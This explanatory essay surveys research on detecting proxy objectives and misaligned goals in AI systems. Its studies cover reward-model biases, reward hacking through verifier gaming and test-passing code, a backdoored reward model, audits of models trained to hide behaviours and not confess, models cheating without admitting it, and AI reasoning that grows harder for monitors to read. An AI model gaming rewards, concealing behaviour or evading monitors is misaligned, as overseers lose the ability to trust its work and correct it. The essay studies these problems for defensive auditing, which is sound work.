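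*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues more generally that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. A measurement shows only how well one formal model of goals fits a system, and another might fit just as well.

Talking about objectives is useful because they can predict behaviour that a fixed rule can't. A second experiment by Langosco and colleagues is better evidence for this than CoinRun. They trained an agent in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner, then moved the cheese. The agent still went to the corner. The route differs from maze to maze and may lead away from the corner for a while, so the rule "move up and right" would not describe it. The objective "get to the corner" describes the agent's behaviour and predicts what it will do in the next maze.

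They turned this idea into a calculation. One side of it assumes that the agent is pursuing some reward function, and the other that it is following some fixed policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions. Each side averages over many possibilities:

p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d)

Here τ is the observed path, R is a possible reward function, d is a possible fixed policy, and η is the prior plausibility of each reward function or policy. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the reward is low but p_agent is larger than p_device.

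In a small grid world, a path that led reliably to the wrong square was about eight million times as probable under the first assumption as under the second, while a path that got stuck was more probable under the second. The calculation distinguishes competent pursuit of the wrong goal from plain failure. However, Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that it quickly becomes intractable in larger environments and that a sensible η is hard to define. The result also depends on the choice of η.

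The distinction can matter in practice even if it is partly a choice of description. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans by predicting the outcomes of its actions and then rating those outcomes. Improving poor predictions will make the agent more useful unless its ratings are wrong, in which case better predictions will help it reach the wrong outcome more competently.

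One way to test for an objective is to change what the system believes would serve it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, asked whether language models do whatever they think their grader rewards. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards a compact way of writing loops in Python while another authority, such as the company's leadership, wants ordinary loops. The other set reverses the two. The measure is

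grader gap = share of compact loops in the first copy − share in the second

If the first copy used compact loops 90% of the time and the second 20%, the gap would be 70 points. A model with a fixed habit of writing compact loops would have a gap of zero, however strong the habit. The average gap was 86 points in a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to exploit its reward, compared with 33 in the unmodified model. The gap also tended to grow during the training of OpenAI's o3, while gaps between authorities other than the grader stayed near zero.

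This makes the claim that a model pursues its grader's approval testable, which the sceptic's account of CoinRun is not. But Højmark and colleagues had to name the objective before they could test for it, and two other approaches have the same requirement. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) measures how far models use their abilities towards a given goal, which distinguishes a model that isn't trying from one that isn't able. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) examines an agent's behaviour and also probes its activations for its beliefs and plans, because an agent with the wrong goal may behave well when that is useful to it.

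### When one model's error becomes another's goal

In CoinRun, the reward was correct, but the agent learned the wrong goal from it. Language models often learn from a reward that is itself a prediction. Developers show people pairs of answers, record which answer people prefer, and train a reward model to score the preferred answer higher. They then use its scores to train another model, the policy, to write answers.

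A reward model is therefore a screening model for answer quality. Nobody observes the quality (Y\*), the label is a person's choice (Y), and length is a familiar proxy feature (P). *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026) describes amplifying such surface features as the most common way for policies to exploit a reward. Unlike job applicants scored by a hiring model, the policy that writes the answers is trained on its scores.

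Suppose that a reward equals quality plus half of length,

R = Q + ½L

where Q and L are independent and each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The correlation between R and Q is 1/√1.25, or 0.89, and the share of random pairs that R ranks correctly by quality is

½ + arcsin(0.89)/π ≈ 85%

A reward model with this accuracy might look good enough to use. Suppose the policy writes several answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. The table shows how many standard deviations above average the chosen answer is.

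| Answers to choose from | Quality | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 10,000 | 3.4 | 1.7 |

Choosing the best of 100 answers with a perfect reward would raise quality by 2.5 without changing average length. The flawed reward raises quality by only slightly less, but the chosen answer is, on average, longer than about 87% of ordinary answers. People would notice that the system was long-winded even if they had never seen the reward.

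The result is much worse if the policy has little room to improve its answers. Suppose it already writes about as well as it can, so the quality of its answers has a standard deviation of only 0.2, while length varies as before. Choosing the best of 100 now raises quality by 0.2 on the original scale and length by 2.3. On these answers the reward ranks only 62% of pairs correctly, though the same reward would still rank 85% correctly if tested on the original answers.

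Training on the reward has a similar effect to choosing among answers. A common method penalises the policy for moving away from its starting point, and the ideal result is

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(R(y)/β)

where π₀(y) is the starting model's probability of writing answer y and β is the strength of the penalty. In the original example, this moves average quality up by 1/β and average length by half as much. The weaker the penalty, the further both go.

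The same formula shows how a small bias in the label can grow. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) traces how a shift in raters' preferences enters the reward model and changes the odds of different answers. For example, if raters should be indifferent between two phrasings but choose one 55% of the time, the usual method of training a reward model gives that phrasing a reward higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. With β at 0.05, its odds rise by a factor of exp(0.2/0.05), or about 55. This assumes that training reaches the optimum, and real training may stop well short of it.

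OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a real case in which its models began to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, available at the time, accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many per response as the rest. OpenAI compared answers to the same problems with and without the creatures. In 76.2% of the datasets it examined, the reward for the Nerdy style tended to score answers with the creatures higher. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy instruction as with it, although the reward had applied only when the instruction was present.

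The goblins are a good example of a reward model's proxy feature becoming a policy's habit, but nothing in the account suggests that mentioning them became an objective. If the model had steered conversations towards folklore so that it could mention goblins later, that would be evidence of an objective.

### Removing one bias at a time

Developers have known about reward models' preference for long answers for years, and some have overcorrected. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school maths problems. Each problem had a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length (about 170 to 180 words on average) and a wordier version of the correct answer (about 480 words). If a reward model's scores depended only on correctness, it would score the short and long correct answers above the wrong one equally often. An older model scored the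 correct answer above the wrong one more often when the correct answer was long. Several newer models, whose developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, did so less often when it was long.

Hedging had a larger effect. When the correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure", the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. A policy trained on such a reward can score higher by sounding certain, whether or not it is right.

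Fein and colleagues then removed concept directions from the reward models' activations, much as Karvonen and Marks did with race. This reduced the biases related to length, hedging and answer order without much loss of accuracy on a general test. It worked poorly for sycophancy (agreeing with the user) and for preferences between the writing styles of different language models.

Even a successful correction can cause a new problem. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained the small language model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on the scores of one of these newer reward models minus a penalty for length. The answers became shorter, as intended. But the model also expressed more confidence and got fewer open-ended factual questions right, while its score on a multiple-choice test stayed the same. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original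 levels, so the penalty caused the change. Some of the change may be a direct effect of brevity, since a short answer has less room for doubts, but the result for the user is the same.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test answers can distinguish a correction that removes a bias from one that moves it to another feature or lowers true quality. This holds even if the true quality of every test answer is known, because two corrected rewards can agree on all of those answers and differ on the ones a policy will learn to write. The test answers are ambiguous data, and the answers the policy later writes in training are the disambiguating data.

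None of the 30 published methods they surveyed had enough reported evidence to show that it had removed a bias. They propose optimising against the corrected reward, then measuring several features of the resulting answers besides the one the correction was for. This can still miss a bias that moves to a feature nobody measures.

*Unlocking the Critic* (2026) shows how hard it is to make a correction exactly the right size. The researchers trained a policy on a frozen critic's scores, which they corrected for length at four strengths. From the weakest correction to the strongest, answer length changed by −35.2%, −4.2%, +12.8% and +33.6%. Neither the shortening nor the lengthening made answers more correct.

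### Editing answers while the reward model learns

The counterfactual pairs that auditors use on hiring models can also be part of training. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, start with pairs of answers in which people preferred one. Simple rules produce versions of the preferred answer with the same content but different formatting, wordiness, tone or stock phrases. During training, the method compares the reward model's margin, which is the preferred answer's score minus the other's, before and after each edit. The sensitivity s is the average size of the change, plus an extra penalty for each edit that reverses the preference. The pair then counts towards training with weight

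w = max(0.1, 1 − s)

If removing the headings from an answer cuts its margin from 0.9 to 0.5, s is 0.4 and the pair gets a weight of 0.6. The model then learns less from pairs it can rank by their appearance.

Liu and colleagues trained two sizes of the language model Qwen3 as reward models and tested them on RM-Bench, whose hard cases pair a plain but better answer with a worse one in a more attractive style. The method raised accuracy on these cases from 41.3% to 50.0% for the smaller model and from 49.8% to 54.4% for the larger. Guessing would score 50%, so the smaller model went from being misled by style to doing no better than chance. The method reduces the models' reliance on style, but evidently much of it remains.

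The timing of the sensitivity measurement also mattered. When Liu and colleagues measured sensitivity only once, before training, accuracy on the hard cases fell to 38.5%, below that of ordinary training. The untrained model had not learned any shortcuts, so its sensitivities were a poor guide to which pairs would teach them. The method edits only the preferred answers, and the researchers have not yet tested whether a policy trained on the improved reward writes better answers.

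### Looking inside reward models

Researchers usually try sparse autoencoders (SAEs) because rules for editing text cover only the features someone thought of. Three recent studies have used SAEs to study rewards.

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) looks for changes that keep an answer's meaning but reverse the reward model's preference. The researchers produced such reversals in three ways. They had GPT-4o reword the most influential words until the preference flipped. They used one fixed phrase to warn that the better answer might be harmful and another to call the worse one helpful and safe. They also tested a deliberately poisoned reward model, in which a single trigger word in the prompt reversed the preference.

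They then trained classifiers to distinguish the altered pairs from the originals. With one leading reward model and a set of safety questions, a classifier that used the raw activations detected reworded pairs with 50.9% accuracy, barely better than guessing, while one that used SAE features reached 94.6%. For pairs with added phrases, accuracy was 68.9% with raw activations and 93.9% with SAE features.

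The contrast is striking, but it comes from comparing altered text with untouched text, so the SAE classifier might partly recognise GPT-4o's wording instead of whatever made the preference flip. A better comparison would use rewordings that didn't change the preference. It is also debatable whether adding the warning keeps the meaning the same, since a reader who couldn't check the answer might sensibly trust it less after seeing the warning.

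Repairing the preferences was harder than detecting the changes. In the same reward model, a learned correction based on SAE features restored 81.3% of the preferences reversed by added phrases, but only 20.5% of those reversed by rewording. Suppressing the suspicious features restored 29.5% of those reversed by rewording, but in another reward model it cut accuracy on a general test from 83.0% to 59.6%.

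A second study traces features back to the training data. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, trained reward models with one and three billion parameters on about 102,000 pairs of answers concerned with safety. For each of 16,384 SAE features, they calculated

s = (h⁺ − h⁻) / (h⁺ + h⁻ + C)

where h⁺ and h⁻ are the feature's total activity on preferred and rejected answers, and C is the average of h⁺ + h⁻ over all features, which keeps rarely active features from getting extreme scores. GPT-4o rated how relevant the highest-scoring features were to safety, and the researchers kept 32. They used these to find the training pairs that taught safety most strongly, reversed the labels on some of them, and trained the reward model again. These are the smaller model's scores:

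| Labels reversed | Safety, random pairs | Safety, chosen pairs | General chat, chosen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 92.3 | 89.4 |
| 0.5% | 93.2 | 83.1 | 89.1 |
| 5% | 92.8 | 71.8 | 91.3 |

Reversing about 500 well-chosen labels did far more damage than reversing 5,000 random ones, and it hardly affected ordinary chat. Removing the 4% of pairs that scored lowest on safety helped by only about two points. The experiment shows that the features identify influential training data, but it doesn't directly show that the reward model relies on them, since nobody switched them off.

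An auditor looking for shortcuts would want the features that SAFER discards. SAFER used GPT-4o's ratings to remove features that separated preferred from rejected answers but had nothing to do with safety, and a proxy feature would fit that description. The same pipeline could probably list candidate proxy features if the auditor kept the low-rated features instead of the high-rated ones.

The third study shows the risk of naming features too soon. Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, collected 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward written solutions. They trained an SAE on a language model's activations for these texts and looked for features of good reasoning. They measured how well the features separated the two groups with a silhouette score, which is near 0 when groups overlap and near 1 when they form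 distinct clusters. All 16,384 features together scored 0.005. The features that best distinguished the groups scored 0.79, so they appeared to capture good reasoning.

Most of that came from choosing the features and measuring the separation on the same texts. A general-purpose SAE, put through similar steps, scored 0.02. The high-reward solutions also differed from the others in obvious ways. They were much longer, and 99% had a final answer in a box, compared with 69% of the others. The box alone gave an AUROC of 0.65. Combining it with length and whether the reasoning section had ended gave 0.70, and a simple classifier that counted words and phrases reached 0.83, or 0.75 on held-out texts.

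Nagilla and colleagues conclude that the features mostly tracked whether a solution was complete. Their figures support the warning better than that conclusion. The 0.70 has a margin of ±0.20, and the word-counting classifier still reached 0.83 after they removed the words connected with final answers. The remaining words therefore also separated the groups, and they might reflect the topic, the style or even the quality of the reasoning. Testing complete solutions with a mistake in the middle would help to distinguish these explanations, because such solutions look finished but their reasoning is wrong.

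## Looking for proxy objectives in agents

Suppose an auditor suspects that the heating firm's recruitment agent is really trying to hire Northgate graduates. Most of the tests described so far were designed for a model that makes one decision about one fixed input, and an agent often doesn't meet their requirements.

| Test | What it needs | What the recruitment agent supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual pair | One decision that might flip, and an edit that leaves everything else alone | Dozens of decisions, each of which changes the situation for the next |
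| Concept direction | A concept someone can name, with inputs that show it | A pattern across many choices, which may have no name |
| Disambiguating data | Cases that the system did not influence | Applicants who saw the advert where the agent posted it |

Even two runs from the same starting point can differ by chance. If a run has 50 steps and each step has a 98% chance of matching the same step in an earlier run, the chance that the whole run matches is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. Nearly two thirds of repeated runs would therefore diverge without any edit, and after they diverged the auditor would be comparing decisions made in different situations.

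An auditor can isolate a single decision by freezing a run partway through, changing one thing and looking only at the agent's next step. But this test can miss an objective that shows only in the combined effect of several steps, because a step such as posting an advert at a college is innocent on its own.

Another option is to change the whole setting and compare the agent's final results, so the two runs don't have to match step by step. Suppose a simulated town has 10 good technicians at Northgate and 20 at another college, Eastfield, and the auditor then swaps the two names everywhere. An agent trying to recruit good technicians should recruit mainly from the college with 20 of them, whatever its name, while an agent trying to recruit Northgate graduates will recruit from whichever college is called Northgate. The test works only in a simulation, where the auditor decides who is a good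 technician.

### Renaming the trains

Renaming has exposed one kind of unintended behaviour. Developers now train many language models on problems where a program called a verifier checks the answer and rewards the model if the answer passes. The verifier's verdict is the label (Y), and whether the model solved the problem as intended is the target (Y\*).

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) tested models on logic puzzles about trains. The model reads a description of each train's cars and whether the train goes east or west, then has to write a general rule that explains the difference, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". A simple verifier checks only whether the answer sorts the given trains correctly, so it would also accept a list such as "train0 goes east, train1 goes west", which contains no general rule.

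To catch such lists, the researchers check each answer on the original puzzle and on a copy in which every train and car has a new name but the same colour, length and other properties. The rule about red cars still works on the copy, but the list fails because the copy has no train0. An answer that passes on the original and fails on the copy counts as a shortcut. The test needs only the model's answer, so outsiders can use it on models whose activations and reasoning they can't see.

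Helff and colleagues found shortcuts in the GPT-5 family and Olmo 3, which had been trained with verifiers, but none in GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 or Ministral, which had not. Across all the models, 40 shortcuts came from the ten easier levels and 458 from the ten harder ones. GPT-5-mini produced none at its lowest reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. Some of the shortcut answers were plain lists. Others looked like rules but named particular cars, so a person skimming them might not have noticed the shortcut.

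The comparison between model families could reflect many differences in how companies built them, so the researchers also ran a controlled experiment. They trained two copies of the same model and changed only the verifier. Partway through training with the simple verifier, a growing gap opened between the share of answers that passed the original puzzle and the share that passed the renamed one. With the renaming verifier, the gap stayed near zero. This is good evidence that the flawed reward caused the behaviour.

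Listing the trains is weaker evidence of a proxy objective, because a model that can't find the rule might give a list as the best answer it has. That would explain why shortcuts cluster in the hard puzzles. Højmark and colleagues' method for measuring reward-seeking could help here. If a model stopped writing lists once it believed that the verifier renamed the trains, it would be responding to what earns a reward. If it kept writing them, the lists would look more like a habit.

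Passing both checks doesn't prove that a model found the intended rule. If the only eastbound train has a red car and the only westbound one has a blue car, "has no blue car" passes on the original puzzle and every renamed copy, even if the intended rule was "has a red car". Renaming exposes answers that only list trains, but it can't distinguish between two rules that classify every train the same way. The experiments also cover only one kind of puzzle.

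### Acting without a task

An agent that pursues the wrong goal must at some point stop responding to the goal in its instructions. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested for this in simulated household chores, science experiments and online shopping. They paused agents partway through tasks and replaced the task description with "xxxx", leaving the history, the current scene and the list of possible actions unchanged. The prompt explicitly allowed the agent to ask what the task was.

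With ten responses to each of 100 to 150 frozen situations per setting, these are the percentages of responses in which the agent acted anyway:

| Model | Chores | Science | Shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 81.3 | 36.7 | 94.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 72.8 | 41.9 | 96.0 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 88.0 | 92.3 | 92.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.5 | 91.6 | 92.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.5 | 91.8 | 99.2 |

Agents were generally more likely to act when the scene suggested what to do next. In the chores setting, GPT-5.6-Sol acted in 99.7% of responses when the scene suggested a next step (for example, when it was holding an object beside a shelf) and in 28.9% when it still had to choose an object or a place. In some responses, the agent noted that the task was missing but acted anyway.

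Putting a book on the nearest shelf is a reasonable guess when nobody has said what to do, so these figures don't show that the agents would ignore a real instruction. Liu and colleagues tested this more directly in a second experiment, where they kept the scene fixed but swapped in a different, complete task for which the originally recorded action was wrong. If the shopping history leads up to choosing a blue shirt and the new task asks for a red one, choosing blue shows that the agent is following the scene rather than the task.

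They ran this test repeatedly while fine-tuning models on recorded runs. In most settings, the models repeated the wrong action more often as training went on. Having the model restate the task first did not solve the problem. In one case, a model correctly wrote that it had to put two mobile phones in the safe, then put the one it was holding in a drawer.

The models also paid less direct attention to the words of the task and more to the current scene. Attention measures how strongly a transformer draws on each earlier word, but it is weak evidence of reliance because later words can carry the same information forward. The swapped tasks avoid this problem because they measure the agent's behavior.

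The likely cause is familiar from the heating firm's 100 past applicants. In a recorded run, the task and the scene usually point to the same next step, so a model can predict the step from either. Liu and colleagues' remedy adds a second task to each training example. L is how improbable the model finds the recorded response, averaged over its words, and

ρ = L(with a different task) / L(with the real task)

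A high ρ means that the response makes much more sense under the real task. Training adds a penalty of

0.3 × max(0, log ρ₀ − log ρ)

where ρ₀ is the ratio before fine-tuning. If ρ falls from 1.5 to 1.2, the penalty is about 0.07, and if it rises there is none. On unfamiliar tasks, the average success rate rose from 42.5% to 47.6% for Qwen3-8B, from 47.1% to 52.6% for Qwen3-14B and from 36.8% to 40.1% for Llama-3.1-8B.

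None of these agents appears to pursue an objective of its own. They follow a cue in the scene at each step, which makes the scene a proxy feature for the task. To look for an objective, an auditor could repeatedly run the heating firm's agent to the end with a blank task, in different simulated towns, and check whether the outcome stayed the same. If the agent filled the vacancies from Northgate in every town, carelessness alone would not explain the result.

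### When the evaluation measures a proxy

Tests of agents can also contain shortcuts. Developers often give an agent a guard, a model that approves or blocks each action before it happens, and they evaluate guards on collections of actions labeled safe or unsafe. *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) examines whether trivial cues could predict the labels in three such collections.

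In one collection of 176 attacks and 400 honest runs, the average length of the agent's commands alone distinguished attacks from honest runs with an AUROC of 0.91. In another, a program that only memorised which tools usually appeared in unsafe steps scored 0.90 on F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of unsafe steps caught. Its score fell to 0.50 on steps from a kind of work it had not seen. In the third, 525 of 731 steps were unsafe, so labelling every step unsafe gave an F1 of 0.84.

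The results also depended on how steps were weighted. TS-Guard, a purpose-built guard, had an F1 of 0.90 on that third collection when every step counted equally and 0.72 when every conversation did, because the harmful conversations were much longer. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on safe and unsafe steps, hardly changed (0.75 and 0.78).

None of this shows that a guard uses the cues. When Demirkiran and Ernstberger compared runs with commands of similar length, one monitor's scores still distinguished attacks from honest runs with an AUROC of 0.90, so the scores did not depend on length alone. To test reliance directly, they took 64 frozen steps and edited one cue at a time. One edit reworded the tag that marks text from outside sources, and another replaced tool names with meaningless ones. A placebo edit changed only the spacing. They repeated each version three times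 to allow for random variation.

Rewording the tag lowered the share of steps that Claude Haiku 4.5 blocked by 8.3 percentage points, and renaming the tools raised it by 11.5 points. Haiku still blocked every unsafe step, so only its false alarms changed. In the same tests, the share that GPT-5.6 Luna blocked changed by 0 and 1 points. TS-Guard changed its decision on three of the 64 steps when the tag was reworded. The researchers had chosen Haiku because its decisions were the most strongly associated with the tag, so its result was unlikely to be typical. Nobody independently checked that the edits preserved the meaning, and the new tag made it more explicit that the text came from an untrusted source. Demirkiran and Ernstberger therefore claim only that the guard is sensitive to these edits.

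The placebo would improve many of the counterfactual tests in earlier sections. For an agent, the auditor can use it to measure how often a frozen step changes when nothing relevant has changed.

### Fifty-six models with something to hide

All these tests begin with a suspicion, for example that a model lists trains or ignores its task. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when the investigator has no initial suspicion. They trained 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours were easy to notice, such as flattering every user. Others, such as slightly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, appeared only in certain situations.

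Only a few of the 14 resemble a proxy objective as the previous section defined it. One model covertly steers conversations towards making users attached to it, which involves many choices. Another writes code that passes the given tests without solving the problem, much like the lists of trains. Becoming more cheerful as a conversation goes on is closer to a habit.

The researchers implanted each of 14 behaviours by training some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 invented documents that described it. They then trained every model not to confess, using one of two methods. The milder method showed the model good examples of not confessing, and the stricter one also penalised confessions. This produced 56 models, one for each combination of behaviour, implanting method and confession training.

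The investigator was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which could chat with the target and use one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run succeeded if any of them described the behaviour. There were 16 runs for each combination of target and tool.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None, only chat | 35.5% |
| Having the target continue plain text, with a helper model | 58.0% |
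| Having the target write the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the target's answer, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without the helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Conversations collected by Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Shifting the target's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools use only the target's inputs and outputs. They worked well because a helper model wrote many varied prompts. When the investigator had to write its own prompts, it often wrote none. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain-text continuation, it never used the tool.

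Tools that use activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest targets, which were trained on documents and with the milder method against confession. On models trained with the stricter method, these tools lowered the rate by 3 to 4 points. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) helped little overall, but they made a large difference with one model that was sceptical of AI regulation when asked about specific laws. Using chat alone, the investigator discovered this in one of 16 attempts. With an SAE, whose features pointed to AI governance and criticism of government, the investigator asked the right questions and succeeded in eight. Three other tools each led to 14 or 15 successes.

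The success rate depended heavily on how the researchers had implanted the behaviour. Averaged over the tools, it was 51.3% for the easiest group of targets and 22.2% for the hardest, which were trained more strictly, on conversations. The best tool found 86.6% and 82.6% of the behaviours in the two groups trained on documents. Since its overall rate was 58.0%, it must have averaged about 31% in the other two groups. In the hardest group, no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 points.

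The investigator often failed to guess correctly even with good evidence. For the model that cheated on programming tests, the SAE found features related to the format of programming competitions, but the investigator still asked generic coding questions. Summaries of conversations with the increasingly cheerful model described its rising enthusiasm, which the investigator mistook for flattery. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that checking a hypothesis is easy compared with thinking of the right one. People looking at heat maps of X-rays had the same difficulty, and it is worse with agents because there are many more things to suspect.

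### Do planted behaviours resemble unplanned ones?

A model trained on 40,000 documents about its own behaviour has learned a description of that behaviour, which may be why auditing such models by having them continue plain text works so well. The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin learned its objective from rewards and never read anything about it, so there would be no description to recover. Models trained on conversations are probably a closer match for behaviour that arises unplanned, and they were also harder to audit.

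Sheshadri and colleagues point out that their models may be too easy to audit in another way. Training a model narrowly on one behaviour changes a small, readable part of its activations, whereas an unplanned behaviour might be spread more widely. But they also trained every model not to confess, and a model with an unplanned behaviour might confess more readily. It is therefore hard to say whether 22% or 51% is closer to what an auditor should expect in a real case, and both may be far off.

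Researchers could plant the cause of a behaviour instead of the behaviour itself. Helff and colleagues did this by training one copy of a model with a flawed verifier. The model developed a behaviour they could check for, without anyone writing examples of it. Doing the same for subtler objectives would be slow and might not produce them, which is perhaps why most benchmarks plant the behaviour directly.

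The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has tested models for cheating, which it defines as pursuing a goal by unintended or unauthorised means. It reports that every model it tested attempted to cheat. The models did not reliably admit it when asked. This establishes that they cheated at particular tasks, but not that they had a proxy objective.

### Adding up faint evidence

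Some objectives may be too subtle to detect in any single answer. Amram (2026), in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions That Prompted Classifiers Miss*, gave a language model a secret wish to harm the user but told it that the situation offered no opportunity to do so, so it should be helpful and honest. The model then answered 300 everyday dilemmas, such as what to do about receiving too much change. Amram removed every answer that revealed the secret.

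The detector is a base model, which has learned to predict text but has not yet been trained to act as an assistant. It reads a description of an assistant, then the question, and calculates how probable the answer is. For two descriptions A and B, the score of an answer x is

Λ(x) = log P(x | A) − log P(x | B)

A positive score means the answer more likely came from the assistant in description A. Adding the scores of 30 answers separated the secretly harmful model from one with no secret instructions, with an AUROC of 0.94. GPT-4.1 did no better than chance when asked to tell them apart (0.48), and the model that had written the answers did worse (0.36).

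The gain from adding scores is about what one would expect from many weak, independent clues. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, the AUROC for k answers is

Φ(√k × Φ⁻¹(AUROC for one answer))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In another experiment, the model had instructions to love either owls or trains and wrote only sequences of numbers. A single sequence gave an AUROC of 0.62. The formula predicts 0.95 for 30 sequences, and Amram measured 0.96.

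This is an attractive way to look for a proxy objective, but the auditor has to describe the candidate objectives first. The secrets also came from a prompt, and an objective that a model learned from its rewards might not affect its wording in a way that a base model could detect.

### Reading the model's reasoning

If an agent writes out its reasoning before it acts, the simplest way to learn its objective is to read that reasoning. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* describes this as potentially far more effective than watching actions and outputs alone, but warns that the advantage may not last. Written reasoning can also be incomplete. Screening models showed biases that their reasoning rarely mentioned, and AISI found that when models cheated, they often had not visibly reasoned about it first.

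More recent tests suggest that visible reasoning is becoming less informative. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had anticipated.

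One of these properties is that models used to need written working for hard problems. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that AISI found GPT-6 Astra could solve, without written working, maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from about six minutes for the previous best model tested. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models leave content out without being told to.

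OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models that predict text better before any further training can also do more reasoning without writing it down. Some design changes also increase this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over what its reasoning contains. The researchers expect reasoning to become harder to monitor as models improve. They call their two measures imperfect proxies because overseers care about whether the reasoning would reveal misbehaviour, which is harder to measure.

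*Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) finds that a misspecified reward can by itself make a model's reasoning less informative. If so, visible reasoning helps the auditor least when a proxy objective is most likely, because a flawed reward is one of the main causes of proxy objectives.

If an agent writes something that points to a proxy objective, that is still strong evidence that it has one. If the heating firm's agent writes that it will advertise only at Northgate because it wants Northgate graduates, the auditor can test this by changing the simulated town. The absence of such a passage has become weaker evidence that the agent has no proxy objective, since a model that can solve a 40-minute problem without writing anything down can presumably choose a noticeboard the same way.

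*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues), a report AISI published earlier in 2026, was less bleak. It drew on 25 expert interviews and examined behaviour, visible reasoning, activations and other sources of evidence. AISI concluded that existing techniques largely work on today's systems, but listed more than twenty ways they could stop working.

### Behaviour or internals?

Activations offer another source of evidence as written reasoning becomes less reliable, but researchers disagree about how useful that evidence is. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral*, by Ryan Greenblatt, argues that evidence from activations is unlikely to persuade anyone to do something costly, such as withdrawing a model. Greenblatt imagines a tool that reads a model's activations and reports that a proposed action would have terrible consequences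 that are unlikely to be accidental. People examine the action and hear the explanation but still can't see what is wrong. Greenblatt doubts they would act, even if theory and experiments strongly supported the tool.

This is a claim about persuasion, and the tool in the story may well be right. Greenblatt also sees uses for evidence from internals. It could lead investigators to an input on which the model does something plainly bad, or support one reading of an ambiguous action. Developers who trust the tool could take precautions of their own. Only part of the evidence needs to be behavioural, so decoded reasoning that looked malign and also predicted what the model did might be enough. But an investigator who searches hard enough for bad behaviour might be able to make any model look misaligned.

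Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, is more concerned with whether such tools are reliable enough. He now thinks people are rigorous only about behavioural tests when they argue that a deceptive AI would find it much harder to fake its thoughts than its words, an argument he once accepted. Tools for reading activations miss features, and nobody has a correct answer to check their results against. A model could also learn to make its internal workings harder to read. Finding signs of deception would give us some evidence, but because the tools might miss them, finding none would tell us little. Méloux and colleagues add that even causal analyses can produce convincing but meaningless findings.

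Nanda still wants to use model internals as one layer of monitoring among several. If two monitors each miss a fifth of bad actions and their misses are independent, only 4% get past both. If they always miss the same ones, the second adds nothing. Nanda suggests 99.9% as a rough standard for high reliability, which would take five such monitors with fully independent errors. Real monitors probably share some errors, as raters do when they all prefer long answers. A probe on activations and a monitor that reads the model's written reasoning may share fewer errors than two monitors that both read the reasoning, which is a good reason to keep a mediocre probe.

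Samuel Marks makes the strongest case for relying on internals. According to *Samuel Marks*, a profile by the research training programme MATS, he leads a team at Anthropic that aims to oversee AI systems by checking whether their cognitive processes look suspicious. People usually compare two models by getting different outputs from them and judging which output is better. That fails when nobody can judge the outputs, or when a model behaves badly only if it expects to get away with it. In both cases, Marks argues, the main thing left to examine is how the model reaches its outputs.

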